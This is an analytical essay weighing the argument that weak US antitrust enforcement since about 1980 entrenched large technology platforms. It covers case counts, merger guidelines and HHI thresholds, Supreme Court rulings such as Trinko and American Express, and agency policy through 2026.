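# Market concentration, barriers to entry and antitrust enforcement in software and AI platforms since the 1980s

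## The argument that weak antitrust enforcement entrenched large technology firms

American antitrust law prohibits monopolization, collusion and harmful mergers. Congress passed the first antitrust statute in 1890, and the same statutes now govern companies that sell software, search advertising and computing power. Many lawyers and economists argue that courts and agencies have applied them too timidly since about 1980. They say this let a handful of technology firms price below cost, shut out rivals and buy up competitors, and that it partly explains the firms' lasting position. Others reply that these firms grew because software has economies of scale, because users gather where other users already are, and because their products were better.

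Most of the firms in dispute run platforms, which are services that bring separate groups together, such as buyers and sellers or app developers and phone owners, and set the terms on which they deal. Amazon's marketplace and Apple's App Store are examples. Wu (2025), in *An Excerpt from The Age of Extraction*, attributes a platform's power to hosting other people's economic activity rather than producing goods. The owner often trades on the platform too, as Amazon does when it competes as a retailer with the outside sellers on its marketplace. A company that sells a payroll program, and lets nobody else trade through it, does not run a platform.

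### Five premises

The argument has five parts, and a reader can accept the early ones and still reject the conclusion.

1. Antitrust enforcement in the United States weakened from about 1980.
2. Software and platform markets are concentrated, meaning that a few firms make most of the sales. The leaders hold market power: they can keep price above, or quality below, the competitive level without losing so many customers that it does not pay.
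3. Barriers to entry protect those leaders, so their high profits do not attract new rivals.
4. The leaders kept their position partly through below-cost pricing, exclusion of rivals and acquisitions that stricter enforcement would have stopped.
5. Stricter enforcement would have produced more competition and better results for users.

Case files and market data can settle much about how enforcement changed and how large the leading firms are. Most of the serious disagreement is over the counterfactual question of whether stricter enforcement would have changed the outcome.

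Amazon, Google and Facebook all started as small entrants after 1980, during the period of weak enforcement that critics blame, so weak enforcement did not keep them out. The claim that it entrenched them must therefore mean that it later helped them keep out new entrants.

### Who makes the argument

Tim Wu's *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) makes the argument on political grounds. Wu, a Columbia law professor who later worked on competition policy in the White House, revives the view of Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis that a corporation may be too large for a free people to tolerate, whether or not its size is efficient. If Brandeis was right, a firm can be too large even when its prices are low. Wu's proposals include banning all mergers that leave fewer than four major firms, breaking up Facebook by undoing its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and creating a power to restructure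 markets that one firm has dominated for ten years or more. His later book shifts the emphasis from size to what platforms take from the smaller businesses that depend on them, which a Washington Monthly review (2025) summarizes as exploitative fees and pricing.

Lina Khan made the legal version of this argument in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (Khan, 2016), which she wrote as a law student five years before she became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). She argued that modern doctrine judges competition by short-term effects on price and output, a measure by which Amazon excels. In her view, the doctrine therefore overlooks below-cost pricing in pursuit of growth and the conflicts that arise when a firm owns the infrastructure its rivals need. This differs from the complaint that officials were idle, because they could apply the doctrine diligently and still miss what concerns her.

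Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, makes an argument about the whole economy in *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration* (2019). He starts from the idea that high expected profits should draw new firms into an industry, and he measures expected profit by Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the book value of its assets. Until the late 1990s, a one-unit rise in an industry's median q was followed by about 10 percent more firms over the next two years. Since 2000 the response has been close to zero, and it has fallen most where lobbying and regulation have grown most. He also makes a comparison with Europe, noting that prices in France fell by half within two years after a fourth mobile operator won a license in 2011. In a passage from his book that BusinessDay quotes, he calls the main explanation "political, not technological."

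This evidence is indirect for technology firms. Philippon discusses telecoms and airlines at greatest length, and he acknowledges that some high-tech sectors mix efficient and harmful concentration. He also writes that "we do not know for sure" why American markets became less competitive.

The fullest statement of the argument about technology itself is the House Antitrust Subcommittee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020). The subcommittee's majority staff spent sixteen months investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, collected nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people. They concluded that each firm controls a key channel of distribution and has used that control to buy, copy or cut off threats. They also blamed the antitrust agencies, finding that the FTC had extensively investigated only one of Facebook's nearly 100 acquisitions, the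 2012 purchase of Instagram. Their recommendations included separating platforms from businesses that compete on them, banning self-preferencing (a platform treating its own products better than those of rivals that depend on it), and presuming certain mergers unlawful. Khan served as counsel on that staff, so the report does not independently confirm her article, but the documents it draws on are new evidence.

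### The statutes and the people who enforce them

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws agreements in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court has limited it to unreasonable restraints, but judges condemn price-fixing, bid-rigging and the division of markets among competitors without hearing any justification. Section 2 makes it unlawful to monopolize, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a ..." Since 1976, companies planning large deals have had to notify the government in advance. The Federal Trade Commission Act, also from 1914, created the FTC and bans "unfair methods of competition."

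This wording is general, and Congress left judges to decide what it forbids, so enforcement can become much stricter or looser without any change to the text.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the FTC share federal antitrust enforcement and consult each other before opening an investigation. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and only the FTC can sue under the FTC Act. State attorneys general sue on behalf of their residents or under their own states' laws. Businesses and individuals file most antitrust suits, and a private plaintiff who wins damages collects three times the loss. A low number of agency cases therefore does not prove weak enforcement if private plaintiffs are filing many. A Supreme Court decision that makes a type of claim harder to prove, however, affects every kind of plaintiff.

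### Why size is lawful

A plaintiff alleging monopolization under section 2 must prove that the defendant has monopoly power in a relevant market and that it acquired or kept that power through exclusionary conduct. Monopoly power is substantial and lasting market power, and a relevant market is the set of products and places that are close enough substitutes to limit one another's prices or quality. According to the FTC, courts rarely find monopoly power when a firm has less than half of a market's sales, and some have required a much larger share. Exclusionary conduct keeps rivals out by means other than offering a better deal. In *Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court contrasted such conduct with growth from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident."

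Having monopoly power is legal in the United States unless a firm also engages in anticompetitive conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Monopoly and Monopolization* notes that American law has no "no fault" monopolization. The Justice Department's *Competition And Monopoly* (2008) describes two cases behind this rule. In *Standard Oil* (1911), the Supreme Court held that size and volume of business are not monopolizing in themselves. In *Alcoa* (1945), Judge Learned Hand explained that courts should spare a firm that outlasted its rivals by skill, because a competitor who was urged to compete "must not be turned upon when he wins." The hope of monopoly profit helps motivate people to take risks, and a lawful monopolist may charge whatever the market will bear. The department withdrew its report in 2009 because its new leadership wanted stricter enforcement, but these precedents still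 stand.

In the Microsoft case, the company had a monopoly in operating systems for IBM-compatible personal computers, which was not illegal in itself. The court ruled that steps Microsoft took to preserve the monopoly were illegal, such as shipping its own browser with every copy of Windows and making rival browsers technically difficult to use.

It is often hard to tell whether a firm is competing fairly or shutting out rivals. A low price may be a bargain or an attempt to ruin a competitor, and an exclusive contract may secure an investment or deprive a rival of customers. Much of the dispute over technology firms is about whether too much enforcement or too little does more harm. The Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) is a leading statement of the worry that "false positive" findings of guilt will chill the competition the law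 exists to protect. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, had the opposite worry. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, quote him on "the error costs of underenforcement."

### The consumer welfare standard and its critics

Since about 1980, judges have mostly decided antitrust cases by the consumer welfare standard, under which they assess how conduct affects buyers through price, output, quality and innovation. Harm to a competitor does not count unless buyers are also harmed.

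Wu traces the consumer welfare standard to Aaron Director, who taught at the University of Chicago, and to Director's student Robert Bork. In 1966 Bork argued that Congress had intended the Sherman Act to serve only consumer welfare. By 1979 the Supreme Court was calling the Act a "consumer welfare prescription." The historical evidence for Bork's reading is weak. Senator Sherman, on whom Bork relied, also spoke of inequality and of the trusts' "kingly prerogative," and Judge Douglas Ginsburg, a critic of the older, looser approach, doubts that Congress had consumer welfare in mind. The standard could still be a good one even if Congress did not intend it.

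Critics also object that judges can measure prices but can hardly measure privacy or an invention that never appeared, so in practice a welfare test becomes a price test. Wu complains that the 2018 challenge to AT&T's merger with Time Warner came down to whether cable customers might pay an extra 45 cents a month. The objection is strongest for services that charge users nothing. Defenders can concede much of this and ask courts to take quality and innovation more seriously, since the standard as written already includes them.

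A defender cannot accommodate the objection about the law's aims. Khan wants the law to protect producers and the health of the market as well as buyers. She wants courts to examine market structure directly: whether a firm's several businesses create conflicts of interest, whether it can carry an advantage from one business into another, and whether the market rewards predatory conduct. Where competition cannot be restored, she would consider regulating a platform as a common carrier, required to serve everyone on fair terms. Wu would return to Brandeis's 1918 test of whether conduct promotes or suppresses competition.

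Ginsburg complained that the older approach let judges pick freely among conflicting values. Wu answers that economists have not delivered the certainty they promised either, and that courts are better at policing a process than at maximizing a quantity. His answer is fair, but it shows only that the present test is uncertain. A judge applying Brandeis's words would still have to tell hard competition from exclusion, which judges already find difficult. The choice of standard matters most where a dominant firm's prices fall while its rivals disappear.

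### The rival account

The other explanation begins with the cost of making software. Engineers must design, write and test a program before anyone can buy it, and that fixed cost is the same for ten customers or ten million. The marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, is often only a little bandwidth and support. With fixed cost *F*, marginal cost *c* and *q* copies sold, the average cost of a copy is *F*/*q* + *c*. Suppose a program costs $100 million to write and $1 a copy to deliver. A firm that sells 100 million copies spends $2 on each, while a rival with the same costs that sells 10 million spends $11. The larger firm can profitably charge $5, which the rival can't match without losing money, even if the larger firm has done nothing wrong. Neither firm could survive by charging the marginal cost of $1, so a price far above marginal cost is weak evidence of abuse in this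 industry. The explanation fits services that run on the seller's own servers less well, since each use takes computing power.

Network effects add to the advantage, because a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The House Antitrust Subcommittee's staff cite a 2018 memorandum in which a Facebook economist called the network effects of the company's products "very strong" and described tipping points, beyond which one network takes most of the market. The staff read this as evidence of monopoly, but it equally supports the view that Facebook might have come to dominate social networking even under strict enforcement.

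Shapiro and Yurukoglu present the rival view. They compare a "decline-in-competition" hypothesis with a "competition-in-action" hypothesis, in which efficient firms adopt technology with higher fixed and lower marginal costs and win customers from weaker ones. Concentration and markups (the ratio of price to marginal cost) would rise under either hypothesis, so economy-wide figures cannot show which is correct. They conclude that the evidence does not show a widespread decline in competition and does not justify dramatic changes in antitrust policy.

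A critic in The Sling objects that their method could never find rising concentration. That seems too strong, because they rely partly on studies of narrowly defined product markets, which found flat or falling concentration but could have found the reverse. A better reason for caution is that they mostly test a claim about the whole economy, and expect competition to have declined in some markets and increased in others. They also leave aside political power, which is the center of Wu's case. They do not oppose enforcement, and Shapiro (2017) had told the Senate that the country needed more vigorous action against mergers between rivals.

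The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, goes further. In *Seventeen Flaws in the Cicilline Antitrust Report on Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), it accuses the House staff of ignoring their own finding that scale brings benefits and of defining markets too narrowly. In *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), it uses Shapiro and Yurukoglu's paper to support its view that competition is "alive and well" in most industries, including high technology. Shapiro and Yurukoglu's paper does not establish this, because if aggregate data cannot prove that competition has declined, they cannot prove that competition is healthy either.

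Another critic of Philippon, the reviewer in Marginal Revolution's *The Great Reversal* (2019), finds little evidence in his book that firms restrict output, as monopolists would be expected to. This is a problem for the case against technology firms, whose output has grown enormously, although output can grow and still fall short of what competition would have produced. Eeckhout (2021), in *Book Review*, accepts that market power has risen but holds that technological change explains at least as much of the rise as antitrust does.

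Eeckhout's position suggests that both explanations can be true of the same firm, which the two camps tend to obscure. Scale and network effects may make a company dominant, and they also make it more valuable for the company to remove the one entrant that might draw the market away from it. Grullon, Larkin and Michaely, whose work Bruegel's *The US Antitrust Counter-Revolution* summarizes, blame both lax enforcement and technological barriers. The accounts differ on how much the contested conduct added to the firm's dominance. If Facebook had never owned Instagram, Wu would expect the two networks to be competing over things like privacy, with little loss to anyone, while someone who emphasizes network effects would expect one of them to have taken most of the market anyway.

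## How far antitrust enforcement has declined since 1980

A decline in antitrust enforcement can mean that agencies bring fewer cases on smaller budgets, that judges have made cases harder to win, or that officials allow mergers they would once have challenged. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an agency may bring few cases because strict rules make lawsuits largely unnecessary, or it may sue as often as ever but lose because the Supreme Court is hostile.

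### Cases and budgets

*The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement* (Lancieri, Posner and Zingales, 2022) compiles most of the available counts of enforcement actions. Its fullest figures for the Justice Department come from Joseph Gallo and colleagues, who reviewed the department's cases from 1955 to 1997.

| Justice Department cases per year | 1955–1979 | 1980–1997 |
|---|---|---|
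| All cases | 52 | 77 |
| Criminal | 21 | 61 |
| Civil | 31 | 16 |
| Against Fortune 500 companies | 21 | 6 |
| Monopolization, exclusion and limits that suppliers put on dealers | about 9 | about 1 |

The total rose because the department was prosecuting far more price-fixing, which Congress had made a felony in 1974. In 1978 the department also began offering leniency to cartel members who confessed. Defenders of the period can fairly say that the department moved its effort toward the one kind of conduct that almost nobody defends. But the defendants were mostly smaller companies, and critics do not claim that Google or Amazon reached its position by fixing prices. Suits over monopolization and exclusion almost stopped, which matters more for the argument about technology firms. Later the total fell too. Tania Babina and colleagues, whom Lancieri and colleagues cite, count about 100 Justice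 Department suits a year in the early 1980s and just over 25 in 2018.

Much of the decline at the FTC was in cases under the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which limits suppliers' ability to give big chains better prices than small shops. FTC complaints under the Act fell from 19 a year between 1961 and 1980 to 0.3 a year over the next two decades. Many economists think the Act protected inefficient shops at their customers' expense, and on that view these cases should be left out of the comparison. Without them, the decline looks much smaller. The FTC filed about fourteen monopolization complaints in the earlier period and six in the later one, too few to show much of a trend, while its complaints about coordination between competitors rose from 1.9 to 7.1 a year.

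Private antitrust suits in federal court also fell, from about 1,500 a year at their peak in the 1970s and early 1980s to little more than 500 by 2010. Part of the cause was *Illinois Brick*, a 1977 Supreme Court ruling that barred most buyers from suing for damages unless they had bought directly from the violator. A change of priorities in Washington cannot directly explain the decline, since private plaintiffs choose their own cases.

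A drop in any of these counts could mean that more companies understood the rules and obeyed them. That explanation works only if the rules stayed strict, and judges and officials were loosening them during the same decades, both for mergers and for the conduct of single firms. Looser rules should have tempted companies to try more. A more likely explanation for many of the missing suits is that conduct that was once illegal had become legal.

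Antitrust enforcement was already weakening under Nixon and Ford, before the usual starting date of 1980. Vivek Ghosal's statistical tests, which Lancieri and colleagues report, date the drop in civil cases, and in monopolization cases specifically, to 1972. Merger challenges fell relative to the number of mergers from 1974. The decline began from a high point. In their 1972 platform, Republicans boasted of a record 87 cases in one year.

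The antitrust budgets of the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division rose relative to GDP from 1955 to 1980, dropped sharply in President Reagan's first term and never recovered. The FTC had one employee for every $3 billion to $4 billion of real GDP between 1940 and 1980, and one for every $12 billion in 2013. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the FTC's staff also police consumer fraud, and an economy that doubles in size doesn't need twice as many antitrust lawyers. But each case now costs more because judges expect elaborate economic analysis. The FTC's Bureau of Economics lost about 115 posts in the 1980s. Congress gave the agencies income from merger filing fees in 1989, then cut their other funding until, in the early 2000s, the fees paid for the whole Antitrust Division.

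The fall in civil suits against large companies is still evidence that enforcement declined, despite the arguments about cartels and deterrence. The argument about inefficient firms weakens that evidence somewhat, because nobody knows how many of the suits that were never brought would have been worth bringing.

### The Chicago school and the merger guidelines

In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled against a merger of two Los Angeles supermarket chains that together had about 7 percent of local grocery sales. Kwoka (2017) uses the case in *U.S. antitrust and competition policy amid the new merger wave* to show how strict policy once was. Most economists at the time expected even a modest rise in concentration to raise prices.

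Economists and lawyers connected with the University of Chicago disagreed, arguing that large firms might earn high profits because they had lower costs, in which case keeping an industry fragmented would waste money. They also thought that a manufacturer that limits competition among its dealers usually does so to sell more, since it gains nothing from higher dealer margins. And they worried about mistaken convictions, which bind later courts, whereas a monopolist's high prices should attract new competitors who bring prices down. This last argument depends on entry being easy, which critics of the technology firms deny.

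By the 1990s, economists using game theory had worked out conditions under which a dominant firm gains by excluding rivals. Their "post-Chicago" work had largely displaced the older view in universities, but it changed court rulings very little.

Chicago ideas reached merger policy through William Baxter, Reagan's first head of the Antitrust Division, who issued new guidelines in 1982 explaining which mergers officials were likely to challenge. They measured concentration by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in a market. A market of five equal firms has an HHI of 5 × 20² = 2,000. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*, so a merger of two 10 percent firms adds 200 points. The same formula allows comparison with the 1968 guidelines, under which officials were likely to challenge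 a merger of two 4 percent firms in a highly concentrated market, an increase of only 32 points.

| Guidelines | Highly concentrated market | Rise in HHI that counts against a merger |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Four largest firms have 75 percent or more | About 30 |
| 1982 and 1992 | HHI above 1,800 | 100 |
| 2010 | HHI above 2,500 | 200 |
| 2023 | HHI above 1,800 | 100 |

The guidelines from 1982 onward also gave companies more room to defend a merger by pointing to cost savings or easy entry. According to Lancieri and colleagues, the higher thresholds of 2010 reflected what the agencies were already doing and were not based on new theory or evidence. Congress had not changed the substance of merger law in the meantime. Carl Shapiro, who doubts that competition has declined across the economy, remarked in 2010 on how far merger enforcement had moved without such a change.

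Guidelines do not bind judges, so Reagan's officials worried that courts might return to the strict merger rulings of the 1960s. They considered asking Congress to repeal the merger provision of the Clayton Act. An adviser warned of the political risk, and they never made the request.

### Which mergers the FTC stopped

Enforcement in practice may differ from the written thresholds. Kwoka measured it using the FTC's published data on 264 mergers between direct competitors that the agency investigated closely from 1996 to 2011. These mergers affected 1,359 markets. The FTC took action in 1,055 of them, including markets where it sued, negotiated changes or saw the companies give up because it was likely to oppose the merger. It acted in 98 percent of markets where the merger would have left a monopoly, 64 percent where four significant competitors would have remained, and 35 percent where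 five would have.

The FTC had released its figures in cumulative batches, so Kwoka could subtract each batch from the next to see the trend. For mergers that left four or fewer competitors, the enforcement rate stayed high and rose slightly. For those that left five, it ranged from about 30 to 45 percent until 2007 and was zero from 2008 to 2011. The FTC had stopped acting against mergers that left six or seven earlier.

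This is better evidence than a case count because it compares similar mergers. Cartel prosecutions and Robinson-Patman cases can't distort it. Deterrence could distort it only if companies had stopped proposing harmful five-competitor mergers but kept proposing harmless ones, and merger policy was not becoming stricter in those years. However, the samples with this many competitors are probably small, since the FTC acted more often when seven competitors remained (24 percent) than when six did (12 percent), which looks like chance. The data also start in 1996, so they don't cover the 1980s, and they exclude the Justice Department. Its record on airlines at least suggests a similar decline, since it allowed a series of mergers between 2008 and 2013 that eliminated three of the large established carriers.

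Kwoka argues that the FTC chose the wrong threshold for challenging mergers, citing research that found price increases after nearly 95 percent of the studied mergers that left six or fewer competitors. Economists tend to study mergers they already suspect are harmful, so the rate for all such mergers is presumably lower. His evidence also has limited relevance to technology, where the disputed acquisitions often involved young companies with little revenue, most of which would not be included in a count of significant competitors.

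### Rulings that raised the burden on plaintiffs

The Supreme Court began making antitrust cases harder to win in the 1970s. In *GTE Sylvania* (1977), it stopped treating a manufacturer's limits on where dealers may sell as automatically illegal and began judging them under the rule of reason, under which a judge weighs harm to competition against the defendant's justification. *Leegin* (2007) did the same for minimum resale prices. *Matsushita* (1986) and *Brooke Group* (1993) made predatory pricing very hard to prove. *Twombly* (2007) required plaintiffs alleging a conspiracy to state facts that make it plausible before they can demand the defendant's documents, which usually contain the proof.

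*Trinko* (2004) concerned a monopolist's duty to deal with its rivals. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone monopolies to lease parts of their networks to new competitors. Rivals in New York, including AT&T, complained that Verizon was not filling their orders, and regulators penalized the company. Curtis Trinko's law firm, an AT&T customer, then sued Verizon for monopolization.

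Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, found that the 1996 Act neither weakened nor expanded antitrust law, and that antitrust law alone did not require Verizon to help competitors. He distinguished the case from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), which he placed at or near the outer boundary of liability. In that case, a ski company ended a joint lift ticket it had long sold with a smaller neighbor, then refused to sell the neighbor its own tickets even at full retail price. It seemed to be giving up profit to hurt a rival. Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, so its reluctance was not evidence of such a motive. Scalia added that forced sharing can discourage investment and turns judges into price regulators, and that antitrust suits add little where a regulator is already at work. All nine justices agreed on the result, but three would have dismissed the case only because Trinko's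 firm was not the direct victim.

Lancieri and colleagues write that *Trinko* "all but shut the door" on suits over refusals to deal. The ruling gives platform owners an odd incentive to exclude rivals from the start, since letting them in and later changing course is legally riskier. Scalia's point about regulators also applies poorly to the large software platforms, because no agency supervised access to them as closely as regulators supervised access to telephone networks. Lower courts have still applied the narrow rule to technology firms. In 2020 an appeals court held that Qualcomm, which designs chips for phones, had no antitrust duty to license its patents to rival chipmakers.

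*Ohio v. American Express* (2018) changed what a plaintiff must prove about a platform. American Express charged shops more per transaction than Visa or Mastercard and barred them by contract from steering customers toward a cheaper card, for instance with a discount. The Justice Department and 17 states sued. The trial judge ruled for them after finding that American Express had repeatedly raised its fees without losing many shops. An appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by five votes to four.

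Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a card network sells a single product, the transaction, to a shop and a cardholder simultaneously, so a court must treat both sides as one market. Suppose a shop pays a fee of 3 percent and the cardholder gets 1 percent back in rewards, for a net price of 2 percent. If the fee rises to 3.5 percent and the reward to 1.5 percent, the net price is still 2 percent. The plaintiffs had to show that the net price was above the competitive level or that the rules had reduced the number of transactions. They had shown neither, and card transactions had grown by 30 percent between 2008 and 2013.

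Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, replied that a market consists of substitutes, and that a shop cannot replace the service it buys with the one a cardholder gets. He also thought direct proof of higher fees should have been enough. Another objection is that customers who pay cash earn no rewards but still pay higher prices if shops pass the fees on.

Lancieri and colleagues expect the ruling to harm enforcement in digital markets for decades, but that may be too pessimistic. Justice Thomas limited it to platforms where both sides join in a single simultaneous transaction, which may include app stores but excludes newspapers that sell advertisements. The government has since won monopolization rulings against Google over search and advertising technology.

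Lancieri and colleagues coded 262 Supreme Court antitrust decisions from 1952 to 2021 as for or against enforcement. Since the 1990s, a majority of the Court has consisted of justices who voted against enforcement in more than 70 percent of their cases. Justice David Souter had praised small business at his confirmation hearing, but he voted against enforcement in 20 of 23 cases. Michael Carrier studied the federal courts more generally and found that plaintiffs lost 221 of 222 cases decided under the rule of reason.

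Both counts are imperfect measures of strictness. The Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear, and often takes one because the justices suspect the lower court was wrong. The coding also gives a technical ruling the same weight as *Trinko*. Carrier's sample may be missing strong claims because defendants settled them. But comparing the rulings themselves is enough to show a decline in this sense. A plaintiff could win in 1970 on facts that would lose today, and that is true whatever happened to cartel prosecutions or deterrence. Anyone defending the change has to argue that the new rules are better, as the Chicago school did.

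### Voters, judges and business

To find out who chose this course, Lancieri and colleagues also searched opinion polls, presidential speeches, party platforms, statutes, executive orders and confirmation hearings. They found almost no elected official openly asking for weaker enforcement. The share of Americans who agreed that many of the largest companies ought to be broken up rose from 38 percent in 1959 to 53 percent in 1981. Most of the antitrust statutes Congress passed after 1950 strengthened the law. Only the Republican platforms of 1992 and 1996 criticized antitrust law, both in connection with health care, and the party's presidential candidate lost both elections.

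"The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement in the United States" concludes that regulators and judges weakened enforcement with little public scrutiny. Senate hearings for antitrust nominees lasted 84 minutes on average under Nixon and 26 under Obama, and nominees learned to give vague answers. In a December 1980 memorandum, Richard Posner and George Stigler of the University of Chicago advised Reagan's transition team to act through appointments and budgets. They warned that going to Congress would antagonize influential constituencies. It is unclear whether anyone followed the memorandum, but what happened was fairly close to what it advised.

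This shows that the public did not demand weaker enforcement, but not that the public opposed it. Many of the polls measure distrust of big business, which a voter can feel without caring whether the FTC sues over dealer contracts. Presidents largely stopped mentioning antitrust after 1980, and Lancieri and colleagues accept that interest may have faded. Baxter, for one, did not hide his views. He told senators in 1981 that he thought collusion between competitors was probably the most important target and that much of the law on supplier contracts was mistaken, and they confirmed him.

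Their account of motive is more speculative. They argue that if academic ideas had driven the change, judges should have followed when economists moved on from the Chicago view. Large companies had more to gain from weaker enforcement. They promoted Chicago scholarship heavily in the 1970s, and their profits rose afterward while productivity growth slowed. This explanation is similar to the Chicago economist George Stigler's theory that industries capture the rules meant to restrain them.

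But a company can benefit from a policy it did not cause, and judges who follow precedent would lag behind economists even if no company had lobbied. The votes do not fit the theory neatly either, since Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Breyer, both appointed by a Democratic president, joined Scalia's opinion in *Trinko*. Scholars at Harvard shared much of Chicago's skepticism, which suggests that the ideas spread partly because people found them persuasive. There is strong evidence that unelected officials made the change, but only circumstantial evidence that business made them do it.

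### From Microsoft to Google

The Justice Department sued Microsoft for monopolization in May 1998 and did not bring another such case against a large technology company until it sued Google in October 2020. In the intervening years, Google grew from a research project into one of the most valuable companies in the world. Over the same period, the FTC brought a case against the chipmaker Intel in 2009, which it settled, and sued Qualcomm in 2017, which it lost on appeal. It also closed an investigation of Google's search business in 2013 without suing over it.

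It is hard to argue that Google was obeying the law throughout the 22-year gap, because the judge who ruled against it in 2024 condemned exclusive contracts of a kind it had been signing for years. Compliance could still explain the gap for other leading firms.

The revival began under a Republican president, with the Google suit and an FTC suit against Facebook two months later. Under President Biden, Khan at the FTC and Kanter at the Antitrust Division added suits against Amazon and Apple and a second suit against Google. In December 2023 they issued merger guidelines that restored the 1982 thresholds. Under the guidelines, officials should also presume harm when a merger gives one firm more than 30 percent of a market and adds more than 100 points to the HHI. They should consider whether a dominant firm is buying a potential rival, and examine a string of small acquisitions as a whole.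 These last two provisions respond to complaints about how the technology firms grew.

### Agency policy in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's second administration at first kept much of the Biden administration's antitrust policy. In February 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the new FTC chair, announced that the 2023 merger guidelines would stay in force, and in April the FTC took Facebook's parent, Meta, to trial.

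The president's control over the FTC changed more. In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners, although a 1935 precedent allowed Congress to protect them from dismissal without cause. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent in June 2026. The decision left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Ferguson has also stopped challenging mergers before the FTC's own administrative judges, so the agency now goes only to federal court. Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* quotes him warning companies that resisting the change could make "your life more difficult."

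The Senate confirmed Gail Slater as head of the Antitrust Division in March 2025, but she had left the post by the summer of 2026. Godoy (2026), in *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head*, reported that the acting head, Omeed Assefi, was also planning to leave. Trump chose Adam Candeub, a critic of the large technology companies, who had his Senate hearing on August 5, 2026, according to Mallon (2026), in *Trump's antitrust pointman could reshape Big Tech cases against Google and Apple*. In the meantime, Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, had taken charge of the division.

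Anonymous sources in *Merger Suits Stall Under DOJ Boss Who Opposes Blocking Deals* (Sisco and Nylen, 2026) say Woodward has described merger reviews largely as a tax on dealmaking and has rejected at least two merger challenges that his staff recommended. By July the staff had prepared another challenge, to a $960 million deal between two makers of military radar components, while senior officials negotiated a settlement. The Justice Department replied that Woodward supports merger suits "when appropriate." It has also introduced narrower document demands for some reviews, a change that lawyers quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* call commercially friendly. CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* reports that in October Woodward urged antitrust lawyers to take temporary posts in the department's new fraud division.

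These are a few decisions over a few months, and nobody has yet compiled figures like Kwoka's for the period, but state officials have acted as though federal merger enforcement had weakened. Several states sued to stop Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery after the Justice Department cleared it without conditions. *DOJ pushes back against state antitrust enforcement* (Primack, 2026) reports that the department then supported Paramount's request that the states post a $1.88 billion bond. Woodward accused some state attorneys general of "antitrust overenforcement" and said that Washington should lead on national mergers. The states have since settled, according to Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*.

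## How concentrated the economy has become, and why

The claim that software and platform markets are concentrated is part of a broader claim about concentration in the American economy. Economists have mostly tested the broader claim, because tax records, censuses and company accounts cover every industry, while good data on a single software market are scarce. They disagree about whether concentration has risen, largely because they define markets differently.

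### What the HHI can show

If three firms have 60, 25 and 15 percent of sales, the HHI is 60² + 25² + 15² = 4,450. If the two smaller firms merge, it rises by 2 × 25 × 15 = 750, to 5,200. The increase and the new total far exceed the 2023 guidelines' respective thresholds of 100 and 1,800. Customers might still gain if the combined firm competed harder against the leader than either firm had alone, but the companies would have to prove it.

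An HHI of 4,450 does not by itself show market power. In the Cournot model, firms sell identical products and each decides how much to produce. A firm with share *s* has a markup (price divided by marginal cost) of *e*/(*e* − *s*), where *e* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. If *e* is 2, the firm with 60 percent of sales has a markup of 1.43. If buyers have better alternatives and *e* is 5, its markup is 1.14, although the HHI is the same.

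The model also shows how efficiency can cause concentration. When *e* is 2, the smallest of the three firms has a markup of 1.08. All three charge the same price, so the leader's markup is higher only because its costs are lower. Its lower costs also make it the largest firm.

### A century of growing firms

The longest record comes from *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024), which uses digitized tables that the Internal Revenue Service has published since 1918. The largest 1 percent of American corporations held 70 percent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent in 2018. A similar calculation for sales gives 60 percent in 1959 and 80 percent in 2018.

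The top 1 percent included about 58,000 of the country's roughly 5.8 million corporations in 2010, selling products as different as insurance and gravel. Kwon and colleagues accept that their figures do not measure market power. The figures are more useful for checking when concentration changed.

The top 1 percent of corporations held an average of 72 percent of corporate assets in the 1930s, 85 percent in the 1970s and 97 percent in the 2010s. Their share rose about as much before 1980 as afterward, even though the earlier period included the strictest merger policy the country has had. A change in policy around 1980 cannot explain that earlier increase. But a share close to 100 percent has little room to grow, and the trend did speed up if measured by the share held by all other corporations. That share fell by almost half between the 1930s and the 1970s, from 28 to 15 percent, and then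 by four-fifths, to 3 percent, by the 2010s.

Concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale trade afterward. The timing in retail fits at least one change in enforcement, because the FTC almost stopped bringing the Robinson-Patman cases that had protected small shops from big chains. It also fits the spread of computerized inventory systems, which big chains could more easily afford.

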